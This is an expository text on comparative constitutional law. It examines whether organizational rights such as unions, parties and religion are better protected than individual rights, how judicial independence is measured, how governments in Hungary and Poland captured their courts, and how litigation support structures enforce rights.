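In this theory, a government adopts an organizational right, people form organizations under it, and those organizations resist when the government later tries to violate it. The government's original motive matters little, whether it copied the clause or added it to please foreign donors.

Suppose a government legalizes independent unions to win a trade deal, and ten years later wants to ban strikes. By then the railway workers' union has 50,000 members, a strike fund, a lawyer and a phone list for contacting members. If the government had promised only free speech, many people would have enjoyed that right for ten years, but there might be nobody responsible for organizing them to defend it.

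In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg describe two obstacles to punishing a government. As in Weingast's account, people have to agree that it broke the constitution, and enough of them have to act. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a 2021 review of the book in which they developed the theory, Linos notes that the book cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on how large a protest has to be. Governments are especially worried by turnouts of 3.5 percent of the population, or 700,000 people in a country of 20 million. An organization's leaders can help with both obstacles by persuading members that the government crossed a line and assuring them that they won't be acting alone.

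Unions, parties and religious groups also keep members more easily than campaign groups do. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people have little reason to pay for a benefit they will receive anyway. Freedom from torture is such a benefit. A union can offer benefits mainly to its members, such as help in a dispute with a manager. Linos contrasts this with the thank-you notes and address labels that advocacy groups send their donors.

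Legal status helps too. A legally recognized organization can open a bank account, rent an office, sue, replace its leaders without dissolving, and keep its members' names from the government. The constitution also protects a union's core activities directly, whereas a human rights group relies on more general freedoms. Many governments have been tightening restrictions on human rights groups.

Chilton and Versteeg count free speech, education, and health care as individual rights, even though newspapers, schools, and hospitals often defend them, because these institutions lack loyal members who would turn out to support them. They do not count courts as organizational rights either. Courts can enforce rights, but they are a branch of the state set up by the constitution, not organizations that citizens form by exercising a right.

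The theory is meant to apply to dictatorships as well as democracies, and to countries without independent courts. Chilton and Versteeg argue that many modern autocrats value their constitutions because they also grant them sweeping powers. An autocrat who wants to be seen following the rules finds it awkward when a church or a union shows that he is not. Chilton and Versteeg don't expect organizations to win every time, and they compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. Linos points out that a delay can sometimes stop a plan permanently.

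### Matching countries

The 2014 working paper version of *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* tried to deal with the selection problem by the matching method that Chilton and Versteeg also used for torture bans. The analysis had four steps:

1. Chilton and Versteeg recorded which rights each constitution contained in each year from 1946 to 2012.
2. From this they estimated how inclined each country was to put rights in its constitution in a given year, which they call its constitutional ideal point. Political scientists use the same idea to place legislators on a line from left to right by their votes, and here the presence of a right works like a vote in favor.
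3. They used the ideal points to calculate how likely each country was to have a particular right. They then matched countries that had the right with countries that did not but were about equally likely to.
4. They compared how governments treated the right in practice, using CIRI's grades for 1981 to 2010.

For example, if a country guarantees the right to unionize and the model gave it a 70 percent chance of doing so, a good match is a country that also had a 70 percent chance but does not guarantee that right. Any difference in how the two treat unions is then less likely to come from a general tendency to write rights into constitutions.

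CIRI grades most of these practices on a three-step scale, from severe restriction to none. Chilton and Versteeg analyzed the grades with an ordered logit, a regression for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. It estimates a coefficient, b, for each right. Having the right in the constitution multiplies the odds of a better grade by e^b, where e is about 2.718, so a coefficient of 0 means no difference.

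Matching can balance countries only on traits that show in the rest of their constitutions. Two countries with similar constitutions may have very different labor movements, and a strong movement can win both a constitutional guarantee and decent treatment. South Africa's largest union federation, COSATU, was founded in 1985, under apartheid. In 1996 it called a national strike to oppose including an employers' right to lock out workers in the new constitution. The unions were organized before they had a constitutional guarantee, and a study of constitutions and government conduct could easily credit the text with what they had already won.

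### What the working paper found

The estimated chance that a government would severely restrict the right to form parties was 31.4 percent where the constitution included that right and 34.7 percent where it did not. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 3.2 percentage points, or about one in eleven cases of severe restriction. For unions, the difference was 3.0 points. The results for association and religion depended more on how the analysis was done.

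These effects are modest. About 35 of every 100 country-years without a party guarantee would fall in the worst category, compared with about 31 of every 100 with one. A government that wants to crush its opponents can usually still do so, which fits the comparison with speed bumps.

The coefficient for party rights is 0.376, which multiplies the odds of a better grade by about 1.46. For a country with a 34.7 percent risk of severe restriction, that would cut the risk to about 27 percent. The reported average risk fell much less, probably because other factors in the model already make success or failure nearly certain for many governments, so a right can change little for them.

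The article published in 2016 used several statistical methods and also found that organizational rights, but not individual rights, were associated with better protection.

### Whether the two kinds of right really differ

That conclusion is a comparison, but much of the evidence for it consists of separate results for each right. As with the clauses on oaths and dismissal, finding a significant effect for one right and not for another doesn't prove that the effects differ.

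In the working paper, the coefficient for free expression was 0.764, about twice the one for the right to form political parties, so the best guess from these data is that guaranteeing free expression helps more. But the free expression estimate rests on only 210 observations, against 1,910 for parties. This is probably because nearly every constitution guarantees free expression, which leaves few countries without the guarantee to use as matches.

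Other things being equal, an estimate's standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The difference in sample size should therefore make the expression estimate about three times as uncertain as the party estimate. If the party estimate only just passed the 5 percent test, its standard error would be about 0.19, and the one for expression would be about 0.58. The expression estimate would then have to exceed 1.1 to be significant, and at 0.764 it would fail. The party estimate may be more precise than this, but the example shows how a right could appear to help twice as much as another and still be recorded as having no detectable effect. The true uncertainty is probably larger for both rights, because many observations come from the same countries in successive years.

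Free movement is a better comparison because its estimate is more precise. If the estimates for parties and movement are independent, their coefficients differ by about 1.5 standard errors, short of the roughly two conventionally required for statistical significance. A gap at least this large would occur about 13 percent of the time if the two rights were equally effective. The evidence for a difference is stronger if the estimates tend to err in the same direction and weaker if they tend to err in opposite directions.

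Even this comparison is rough, because coefficients from separate logit models are not strictly on the same scale. The same effect on government conduct would produce a larger coefficient in a model that explains more of the variation in that conduct. So the working paper provides some evidence that party and union rights work, but only weak evidence that they work better than individual rights.

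### Party rights and free elections

The measure of party rights is also flawed. CIRI has no grade for how freely parties can organize, so Chilton and Versteeg used its grade for whether elections are free. The two usually go together, but a government can allow a dozen parties and rig the count, as Mubarak's Egypt did for years. The grade is therefore an imperfect test of the theory that parties defend their own right to exist, since fair elections depend on much besides parties.

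The proxy matters most when a dictatorship ends. Most communist constitutions promised free speech but reserved power for one party. When those regimes fell around 1990, their successors added a right to form parties and held free elections, often within a year or two of each other. In the data, a country's grade therefore jumps around the time it adopts the right. Speech also became much freer, but the old constitution already had a speech clause, so the data contain no new adoption to link to the improvement. The same political change can therefore make a party clause look effective and a speech clause look ineffective.

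Freedom of movement is a fairer test because the Soviet constitution of 1977 did not include it and Russia's 1993 constitution does. If the fall of communism explained the whole pattern, freedom of movement should have improved too, but Chilton and Versteeg found no significant improvement. This somewhat supports their theory, though the difference between movement and parties is the one that falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

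CIRI's grade for workers closely matches what a constitutional right to unionize promises, because it measures freedom of association at the workplace and the right to bargain collectively. This makes the union results the better evidence for the theory, even though the estimated effect is slightly smaller.

### The wider test in the book

*How constitutional rights matter* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2020) extended the research to eight rights and added case studies of five countries. Its statistical analysis uses constitutional texts from 194 countries between 1946 and 2016. *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, also by Chilton and Versteeg, illustrates the method with the right to unionize, using four comparisons, each a stricter test than the last.

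Countries that have the right treat workers slightly better than countries that don't. The analysis follows countries from five years before they adopt the right to five years after, and their treatment of workers improves noticeably, starting in the year of adoption. Over the same eleven years, workers' rights gradually get worse in a control group of countries that did not change this right, as they do around the world. A regression on the same events adjusts for other factors that might affect both adoption and practice, and the association remains positive and statistically significant. The analysis also includes ten regression models for each of the eight rights.

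The table sets the two rounds of research side by side.

| Right | 2014 working paper | 2020 book |
|---|---|---|
| Form parties | Severe restriction 3.2 points less likely | Better protection |
| Unionize | Severe restriction 3.0 points less likely | Better protection |
| Religion | Less robust | Better protection |
| Association | Less robust | Not among the eight |
| Expression | Large but very uncertain estimate | Little change |
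| Movement | No significant effect | Little change |
| No torture | Not covered | Little change |
| Education, health care | Not covered | Little change |

The book's method improves on the matching study because it follows the same countries over time. Three of the eight rights were associated with better protection, and they are the three that the theory calls organizational. If three improvements had been spread at random among the eight rights, the chance of their falling on exactly those three would have been 1 in 56.

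That figure overstates the evidence for the theory, though. It rests on the assumption that Chilton and Versteeg sorted the rights before they knew the results, which is only partly true. They had singled out parties and unions by 2014, but by then they had also seen the less robust results for association and religion. The book's main list keeps religion and drops association, which they say they have studied in other work. Dropping it may be justified, since a general right of association overlaps with the rights to form parties and unions. Their summary also describes the theory as developed to explain the findings. And the rights don't improve independently, because a government that stops harassing unions often stops harassing churches in the same year.

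If a union rights clause works by letting unions form and grow, its benefits should build up over years, but treatment of workers improved in the year of adoption. Existing unions may have used the new clause at once. Or the government that adopted it may already have been friendlier to unions, or the clause may have influenced the human rights reports that CIRI bases its grades on. Only the first explanation fits the theory, and in that case the clause helped unions that already existed rather than creating new ones.

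CIRI's data begin in 1981, so a full eleven-year window exists only for rights adopted between about 1986 and 2005. Constitutions gained rights fastest in the 1990s, when many countries were also replacing their regimes, and the regressions cannot fully separate the effects of new rights from those of regime change. Chilton and Versteeg say that the regressions cannot establish causation, and they use the case studies to examine how the organizations behaved.

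Researchers also cannot distinguish a lasting effect from a delay with a five-year window. If rights only slow governments down, a government might need six years to get around one, and the study would count that right as a success.

### Evidence that doesn't come from comparing countries

Some of the book's evidence avoids the selection problem. Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, describes survey experiments in Turkey and the United States. Some Turkish respondents read that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution's free speech clause, and some American respondents read that torturing terrorist suspects for information violated the Bill of Rights. The information barely changed support for either policy.

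Chilton and Versteeg conclude that citizens who aren't bothered by a violation won't organize against it, but both experiments concern individual rights. Comparing individual with organizational rights would require a matching experiment in which respondents learn that closing a union, a party or a church is unconstitutional. If that didn't bother them either, organizational rights could still hold better, but only because members resist, not because the wider public sympathizes with them.

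Chilton and Versteeg also surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries about rights that come from court rulings and other sources as well as from the text, which helps with countries like Australia. They also discuss the constitutions of Native American tribes, as closer to a natural experiment. Dyevre considers the book the strongest and most comprehensive evidence yet on whether constitutional rights work, although he thinks some of the case studies, particularly on free speech in Poland and health care in Colombia, stray from the argument.

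### Where the line between the two kinds falls

Linos questions whether rights can be classified by how much organizational support they have. The theory counts religion as organizational because people typically practice it in groups, though they can also pray alone. But most people who exercise free speech in public also do so through an organization, such as a newspaper, a publisher or a campaign. Linos also thinks the theory gives too much weight to material benefits. People join religious movements, human rights groups and nationalist groups partly for belonging and purpose, which can hold an organization together even if it offers little else.

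Linos also finds "coordination" an awkward word for what rights do. In the textbook example, drivers don't care whether everyone keeps left or right as long as everyone does the same, but people in a dispute over rights care a great deal which side wins. She doubts, too, that a clause as vague as "everyone has a right to free speech" gives people much to coordinate on. Vagueness could instead explain part of the pattern, since closing down a party is a more obvious violation than fining a newspaper for an article. Organizational rights might then do better because violations are easier to spot, and the organizations themselves would matter less.

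Eight rights are also a small sample. Dyevre lists several that the book leaves out, including property, equal treatment and a fair trial, often because no reliable measure of practice exists. Keith's early study found that guarantees of fair and public trials were associated with less abuse, even though defendants have no organization like a union to defend the right. But the political scientist Beth Simmons, in research on human rights treaties that Linos cites, thought fair trials less likely to be enforced than religious freedom because the people who need them are few and powerless. Property would be another useful test. A person can own a house alone, but banks and business associations have strong reasons to defend ownership, so it is not obvious whether to count property as an individual right or an organizational one.

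### The pandemic as a test

In 2020 governments restricted almost every right at once, which let Linos examine whether organizational rights held up better. Overall she found no clear answer, because every right in the book was restricted somewhere and it was too early to know which restrictions would last. Restrictions on union activity did not seem to spread widely, and she saw no global threat to the right to form parties, though governments did postpone elections.

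She then compared religion with education, since worship and schooling both usually take place in groups and carried a risk of infection. In April 2020, schools were closed nationwide in 166 countries, affecting more than 1.6 billion learners. Many places also banned religious gatherings, but religious organizations resisted. Most US states exempted them from social distancing rules, and in Israel ultra-Orthodox leaders helped force the government to drop a plan for local lockdowns. Religious organizations also lost some disputes, including several at the US Supreme Court. One study of pandemic litigation found that lawsuits were common among religious groups but rare among parents' groups.

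The comparison supports the theory's claim that organizations act, and it includes some examples of them getting results. It is less clear that the difference comes from the rights themselves. Many parents were afraid of the virus and wanted schools closed, so their silence may have been agreement. Congregations also existed long before any constitution protected them. Parents can organize when they choose to, which suggests that the distinction is partly historical rather than inherent in the rights.

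### Whose rights an organization defends

The pandemic also showed that an organization defends its own members first. In several places, teachers' unions pressed for remote lessons while many parents wanted classrooms open. Linos regards this as consistent with the theory, because the better-organized group was the one heard. But the right at stake was the pupils' right to education, and the unions represented teachers.

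Strong organizations can also endanger individual rights. Linos recalls that for many years the Russian Orthodox Church didn't need to assert its rights because it was too powerful for Putin's government to challenge. In the Pussy Riot case, Chilton and Versteeg note, the court upheld the right to worship as a collective right of the Orthodox community. The ruling protected an organizational right but harmed three women who were exercising an individual one. A measure of religious freedom based mainly on the majority church would count this outcome as a success.

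A constitution may therefore protect unions, parties and churches fairly reliably but do little for people who belong to none of them. It may also do little for members of small organizations, such as a banned sect, that cannot bring 3.5 percent of the population out to protest.

### The reply and the question of replication

Critics have also questioned the research's methods. Chilton and Versteeg (2021), in *Measurement and Causal Identification in Constitutional Law*, answered Petersen and Chatziathanasiou's review of the field. The Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies' *How Constitutional Rights Matter by Mila Versteeg & Adam Chilton* (2023) collected comments by several scholars, including Yoav Dotan's *Organized Constitutional Rights and Individual Freedoms* (2023) and Shai Dothan's "From the Temptation to Freeride to the Need for Legitimacy". Legitimacy gives governments a different reason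 to comply from the one in the theory, since they may keep their promises so that they don't lose the respect of people who would never join a protest.

In their reply, *Beyond Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg (2023) discuss the need for better data on constitutional rights, more work across disciplines and new methods. They also discuss possible additions to the theory, including how courts interpret constitutional texts, their role in enforcement, and how different groups mobilize. Better data would help most with party rights, where a direct measure of how freely parties can register, meet and campaign could replace the grade for free elections.

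Dyevre advises readers not to treat the results as settled until other researchers have replicated them. He adds that matching, the method behind the 2014 estimates, relies on "heroic assumptions" by the book's own account. The 2025 study of rights inflation is not such a replication, because it is by the same two researchers and examines the total number of rights. It sorts its 102 rights into five groups by subject, placing labor rights with health care and education. Sorting them by whether people exercise them through organizations would provide direct evidence on the theory.

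The data behind *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) are public, so anyone can test the contrast directly. A single model covering all six rights could estimate how much more organizational rights help than individual ones, with a margin of error for that difference. This would show whether a gap as large as the one Chilton and Versteeg found between the right to form parties and freedom of movement could easily be due to chance, but not whether the constitutional texts caused the improvement.

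## Do formal guarantees make courts independent, and do independent courts protect rights?

Most people would expect judges, rather than unions or churches, to make a government keep its constitutional promises. Aid agencies have spent heavily on that expectation. The World Bank alone had put $2.9 billion into legal reform since 1990, according to a count cited in Chilton and Versteeg's *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018). Courts can do this job only if judges are able to rule against the government and officials obey their rulings. Constitutions try to make this possible with guarantees such as long terms and protected salaries for judges. As with rights, researchers distinguish de jure independence, which the law promises, from de facto independence, which judges have in practice.

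### Scoring independence

In 2003, the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt published two scores of judicial independence, which *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (Voigt, Gutmann and Feld 2014) updated. Both scores cover only a country's highest court, because a government can pressure one court more easily than hundreds. The de jure score averages 12 features of the law. The de facto score combines eight facts about what happened between 1970 and 2010.

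| Aspect | De jure score | De facto score |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Judges serve for life or until retirement age, and nobody can reappoint them | Average years served, and whether they match the law |
| Appointment | Other judges or lawyers choose, rather than one politician | Not scored |
| Removal | Only through a legal procedure | Whether the government has removed any judge early |
| Money | Politicians cannot cut salaries, and pay matches comparable jobs | Whether judges' pay and the court's budget kept their value |
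| Powers | The constitution establishes the court and is hard to amend; the court can review laws; citizens can reach it | Whether anyone changed the court's legal basis or its number of judges |
| Working methods | A fixed rule assigns cases, and the court publishes its decisions | Not scored |
| Obedience | Not scored | How often other branches failed to carry out rulings |

Each feature gets a score from 0 to 1. For length of service, for example, Voigt and colleagues multiply the average number of years by 0.05, so a court whose judges serve nine years gets 0.45 and one whose judges serve 20 years or more gets 1. Judges, law professors and activists in each country answered a questionnaire that asked for facts about the courts, not opinions of them.

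The de facto score leaves out who appoints the judges, which is a serious gap. A dictator who fills the court with friends and relatives never needs to dismiss them, cut their pay or ignore their rulings, so his court can score well. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Autocracies score almost the same as other countries on de facto independence in their data, which suggests that this omission distorts the results.

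Other researchers rely on judgment. CIRI grades the independence of each country's courts, and V-Dem asks experts how often the highest court merely goes along with the government's wishes and how often the government complies with rulings it dislikes. These ratings can identify an obedient court, but they are as open to bias as other expert ratings. The political scientists Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton combined eight measures into one. They treat each as an imperfect measure of the same hidden quantity and estimate the value between 0 and 1 that best fits all of them, with a margin of uncertainty. Their estimates cover 200 countries from 1948 to 2012.

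### From the text to the courtroom

Across 114 countries, Voigt and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between scores for the highest court's independence in law and in practice. A country's laws on its highest court therefore gave almost no indication of how the government treated that court.

Feld and Voigt also asked whether judicial independence affects the economy. Once investors have built a factory, a government gains by seizing it, and investors who foresee this will not build. A court that can stop the seizure solves this problem only if investors have seen it rule against the government before. Feld and Voigt's *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003) compared 57 countries and found that de facto independence went with faster growth, while de jure independence did not. The retest, which used up to 104 countries and growth from 1990 to 2008, found the same. The estimates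 imply that moving from the bottom of the de facto scale to the top would raise a country's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points. A more realistic improvement of one standard deviation goes with 0.3 points, which over 18 years would leave people about 5 percent richer.

Some of this link may come from how the score is built. Two of its eight items are whether judges' pay and the court's budget have kept up with inflation, which is easier in a growing economy. The score also covers the same years as the growth figures, so growth may have helped the courts. The de facto scores from the two rounds correlate at only 0.35, which is low for a measure that covers decades and is meant to change slowly. Voigt and colleagues find that figure reassuring, but it also suggests a good deal of noise.

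Adding 12 features into one score can hide the one or two that matter. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, examined the guarantees separately and found that only the rules on choosing and removing judges improve independence in practice, and that they work in combination. Neither would be enough alone. If the president picks every judge, a rule against dismissal protects his loyalists from the next president. Judges picked by an independent panel still have to worry about displeasing a president who can dismiss them.

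Melton and Ginsburg found that formal guarantees had the strongest effect on judicial independence in authoritarian regimes and in countries with checks on the executive. The result for authoritarian regimes is surprising, since a dictator should find it easiest to ignore the rules. One possible reason is that voters, newspapers and rival parties already protect judges in established democracies, so a constitutional clause adds little. The effect of checks on the executive is easier to explain, since a rule on dismissing judges is more useful if a legislature can object when the president breaks it.

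In *Judicial Independence in the EU*, Gutmann and Voigt used the EU Justice Scoreboard, the European Commission's yearly comparison of national courts, and found that citizens see their courts as less independent in countries with more formal safeguards. Political incentives and differences between legal systems did not explain this, but culture was a better explanation. In countries where people generally trust strangers, courts are more independent in practice and the law contains fewer guarantees.

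If trust drives both formal safeguards and judicial independence in practice, the safeguards need not do harm. Politicians in a high-trust country may leave judges alone without a rule requiring it, while drafters in a low-trust country write detailed rules because they expect politicians to interfere. Those rules could reduce interference and still leave judges in the low-trust country less independent than those in the high-trust one. The study covers fewer than 30 member states and measures practice by citizens' impressions, so it cannot establish how much the rules themselves achieve.

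### Whether independent courts make written rights count

Many studies have found that countries with independent courts generally respect rights more. Chilton and Versteeg tested the narrower claim that a written right makes more difference where a court can enforce it. They looked at nine rights, the eight in their 2020 book plus gender equality, using the same matching method as in their earlier work. They counted a country as having an independent constitutional court if it had CIRI's top grade for judicial independence and its courts could review whether laws were constitutional.

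The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the approximate 95 percent range, calculated from the published standard errors. The torture figures use a different scale from the others.

| Right | Effect of the right without such a court | Extra effect with one | Range of the extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unionize | 0.815 | −0.405 | −2.25 to 1.44 |
| Form parties | 0.652 | 0.386 | −1.00 to 1.78 |
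| Religion | 1.080 | 0.962 | −0.28 to 2.20 |
| Expression | 0.236 | −1.603 | −5.75 to 2.54 |
| No torture | −0.288 | 0.481 | −0.09 to 1.06 |

None of the extra effects is significantly above zero, and the same is true for the other four rights. Chilton and Versteeg find no consistent evidence that independent courts strengthen the enforcement of constitutional rights.

The ranges are very wide, however. If the figures for parties are logit coefficients, as in the 2014 paper, an independent court could cut the odds of better treatment by almost two-thirds or multiply them nearly sixfold, so the data are too thin to tell whether it helps or hurts. For free movement, the extra effect is −13.066 and statistically significant, but the same model implies that an independent court multiplies the odds of a better grade by over a million in countries without the right. Such estimates usually arise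 when a category contains few countries and nearly all of them have the same grade. The closest to a positive result is the estimate for torture, which just misses the lenient 10 percent threshold for significance.

The test could also miss courts that do a great deal to protect rights. Where judges protect a right that the constitution omits, as in Australia, people have the right whether or not it is written down, so writing it down will seem to have no effect. Two earlier studies that Chilton and Versteeg cite fit this reading. Frank Cross compared 53 countries and found that independent courts did not strengthen constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but that independence mattered more where the constitution had no such protection. Charles Crabtree and Michael Nelson found that independent courts reduce the effect of some written rights.

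Judges who are independent of the government may not side with people whose rights are in danger, either. Turkey's Constitutional Court strongly defended the secular state and banned two predecessors of the party that now governs. In doing so, it overrode the right to form a party, one of the few rights that seem to hold in practice. *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026) identifies five ways judges damage democracy and finds them even in courts that are free of the elected government. It traces them to how countries choose judges, arguing that a court can be captured when the rules let one person or group decide.

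### Why a government obeys a judge

Chilton and Versteeg describe two explanations for why governments obey courts. One is legitimacy. If the public respects a court, a government that defies it loses support even among people who dislike the ruling. *Can Judicial Resistance Last?* (2025) cites polls in which most Americans say a president should obey the courts, although many of them also want leaders who will "break some eggs." A study of 18 high courts in Europe found that courts build public respect by pleasing different groups in turn.

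The other explanation is that courts are useful to governments. A court can settle who won an election or which level of government may levy a tax, and politicians put up with some unwelcome rulings to keep that service. Egypt's rulers created an independent constitutional court to attract foreign investors and obeyed it for years. Parties that expect to lose power one day may also want a court that will protect them afterward. These benefits come mostly from disputes about the structure of government, and the government gains very little from a ruling that stops the police from beating suspects.

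Under either explanation, a court that rules against the government too often will lose its protection. Judges know this, so they interpret a harmful law narrowly instead of striking it down, delay the effect of a ruling, or decline to hear the case. Russia's Constitutional Court gave religious minorities one of their biggest victories by interpreting a law as not applying to groups already registered. The first version of that court had been bolder. It ruled on several fierce political disputes, and President Boris Yeltsin suspended it in 1993, two years after its creation.

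Judges also depend on people with the money to bring cases. Torture happens in secret and is rarely authorized by a law that a court could strike down.

Staton, Reenock and colleagues (2018) accept that judges bend to political pressure but argue that they can still protect democracy. *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?* uses data from all democracies over more than 100 years and concludes that judges make democracies more stable by giving reasons for caution both to leaders and to the people whose support they need. The 2022 book of the same title describes three ways this can happen. Courts help leaders show why they made a choice that looks illegal, lead them to make fewer such choices, and make the opposition readier to accept the ones that remain.

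Suppose a president declares a state of emergency and claims to have intelligence about a planned attack. The opposition cannot tell whether he is lying, and may take to the streets or turn to the army. If a court that sometimes rules against him reviews the evidence and upholds the decree, the opposition has a reason to wait. If he expects the court to reject the decree, he has a reason not to issue it. A court that approves everything would have neither effect. Even an independent court needs the president to fear his opponents or his own backers, because otherwise he can ignore its rulings. Oxford Political Review's *The Need for Judicial Re-equilibration after Democratic Backsliding* (2025) gives Colombia as an example of a court restraining a president. In 2010 its Constitutional Court blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe, a popular president, and he left office. In 2025 South Korea's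 Constitutional Court removed a president who had declared martial law.

One line of research measures whether democracies survive, and the other measures whether governments respect individual rights. Democracies can survive for decades while their police mistreat prisoners, so courts may do more to stop coups and power grabs than to protect individual rights. Landau notes in *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review* that some constitutional theorists think political pressure makes judicial review unnecessary, while social scientists who study rights tend to think the two work together. If pressure and review do work together, an average over all countries with independent courts will understate what courts achieve where organized groups back them.

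### Capturing a court by law

A government that will not accept a court's rulings seldom needs to close the court. Tiede's *Judicial Tenacity in the Shadow of Backsliding* presents data on 49 countries in which executives significantly reduced the courts' independence. Most ways of doing this are lawful or look lawful. Parliament can add seats and fill them, lower the retirement age to force out senior judges, or remove whole subjects from the court's jurisdiction. Democracies use some of these methods too. In 2016, Republican legislatures enlarged the supreme courts of Arizona, from five judges to seven, and Georgia, from seven to nine.

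Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed between 1990 and 1995. In 2010 the Fidesz party won over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution alone. Fidesz removed the opposition's veto over nominations to the court, added seats to the court and filled them with supporters. It also barred the court from reviewing many laws on public finance and ended the right of any citizen to challenge a law. Then it lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was age discrimination, but by then other judges had taken many of the senior posts.

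Law and Justice, the conservative party that won Poland's 2015 election, could not amend the constitution and used ordinary laws instead. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in five judges whom the outgoing parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in five whom the new parliament elected. The tribunal ruled that three of the first five had been properly elected, but those three never took their seats. Parliament then raised the number of judges the tribunal needed to decide a case. The tribunal struck down that change, but its judgments take effect only on publication under Poland's constitution, and the government declined to publish the ruling.

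In 2017 Poland's parliament took over from judges the power to choose the 15 judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for every judgeship. The constitution requires the 15 to be judges but doesn't specify who elects them, so the government could claim to be complying with it. In 2018 a law cut the retirement age at the Supreme Court from 70 to 65, which would have forced out more than a third of its members unless Poland's president let them stay. One of them was the court's president, whose six-year term is set by the constitution. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the judges returned.

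Poland's constitution still guaranteed judicial independence, and most of the features in the de jure score had not changed. The exceptions were the rules on choosing and removing judges, the two that Melton and Ginsburg found to matter. The EU succeeded with the Supreme Court partly because it could impose large fines and withhold money, and few countries outside Europe answer to a court backed by such penalties. The European courts have issued dozens of judgments on the independence of national judges, and Bustos Gisbert, in *Judicial Independence in European Constitutional Law*, shows that they now recognize a judge's own right to independence as well as a litigant's right to an independent judge.

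### Restoring Poland's courts

Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office that December promising to restore the courts. In February 2024 the European Commission agreed to release up to €137 billion in frozen funds. It based the decision on the new government's plans, as parliament had not yet changed any of the main laws.

By then the restructured council had put forward more than 2,500 judges for appointment or promotion. Many lawyers regard those appointments as defective, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly found that panels containing such judges were not lawful courts. But dismissing all these judges by statute would be another purge and would cast doubt on a vast number of ordinary judgments, including divorces and criminal convictions. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned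 in 2024 against canceling the appointments wholesale.

The coalition also needed the president's signature. Duda sent its bills on the council and the tribunal to the Constitutional Tribunal for review, which let the existing judges rule on a plan to replace them. Karol Nawrocki, who won the presidency with Law and Justice's support, succeeded him in August 2025 for a five-year term. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the lower house, and the coalition did not win that many seats in 2023.

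In March 2024 Poland's lower house passed a resolution declaring that the Constitutional Tribunal was improperly constituted, and the Tusk government stopped publishing its rulings. The Law and Justice government had also withheld rulings from publication in 2016, when the tribunal's judges had a much better claim to their seats. The Tusk government has a reasonable legal argument that the two cases differ, but Polish citizens now have to decide which politicians to believe about which laws are in force.

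## Who brings the cases that turn written rights into enforced ones?

The fight over Poland's courts was about who the judges would be. But even independent judges can rule only on the cases that reach them, and most people whose rights a government violates cannot afford years of litigation. In *The Rights Revolution*, Epp (1998) argues that a bill of rights and sympathetic judges achieve little unless someone keeps bringing cases, which requires what he calls a support structure of advocacy groups, willing lawyers and money.

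Epp, a political scientist, set out to explain why the United States Supreme Court began to focus on individual rights. The share of its decisions concerning individual rights other than property rose from less than 10 percent in the mid-1930s to almost 70 percent by the late 1960s. Americans usually credit the Bill of Rights, liberal justices or a growing public awareness of rights. Epp thinks all three helped, but that the pressure came mainly from below.

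### What one case took

Early one morning in October 1958, nine Chicago police officers forced their way into the home of James and Flossie Monroe without a warrant. They made the couple and their six children stand half-naked in the living room while they ransacked the house, and then questioned James for ten hours about a murder he had nothing to do with. Two lower courts held that the family could not sue the officers in federal court, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that they could.

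The Monroes had help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a membership group that litigates over rights. Its Illinois branch had published a study of secret detention by the Chicago police, which estimated from a random sample of court cases that the police illegally held about 20,000 people a year. Justice William Douglas asked for a copy, cited it in a speech and later wrote the Court's opinion. The main author of the family's brief had been one of the ACLU's leading lawyers since the 1920s. The ruling let victims sue officers but not the cities that employed them, so the legal arm of the NAACP campaigned for the right to sue cities too, and the Court allowed such suits in 1978.

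The family could hardly have paid for this alone. Suppose a case costs $100,000 to take to the Supreme Court and the plaintiffs can expect $20,000 in damages. A lawyer who works for a share of the award would turn the case down. If winning would prevent 20,000 illegal detentions a year, and each person spared would value that at $50, the victory is worth $1 million a year. But none of them has much reason to pay for a stranger's lawsuit, which is the problem Mancur Olson described. An organization can solve this problem by collecting money from people who care about the principle.

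This complicates Chilton and Versteeg's contrast between organizational and individual rights. The Monroes were not exercising a right that creates an organization, but an organization, the ACLU, defended them. Individual rights may therefore be enforced in countries where other people have built groups like the ACLU.

### Four countries

To separate the support structure from other explanations, Epp compared the highest courts of four countries with similar legal traditions. He recorded the share of their cases that concerned rights at five-year intervals from 1960 to 1990, and looked closely at women's rights and the rights of criminal defendants.

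| Country | Bill of rights | Sympathetic judges | Support structure | Growth in rights cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since 1791 | Clearest from 1953 to 1969 | Large, growing since about 1910 | Strong |
| Canada | Since 1982 | Since the early 1980s | Growing, mostly since 1970 | Strong |
| Britain | None | Modestly active in the 1960s and early 1970s | Smaller, growing since 1970 | Modest |
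| India | Since 1950 | Late 1970s and early 1980s | Weak | Weakest |

In 1916, 125 years after the adoption of the Bill of Rights, the U.S. Supreme Court still almost never considered individual rights. Its attention to them began to grow well before liberals won a majority on the Court, but after the NAACP, the ACLU and similar groups had started work.

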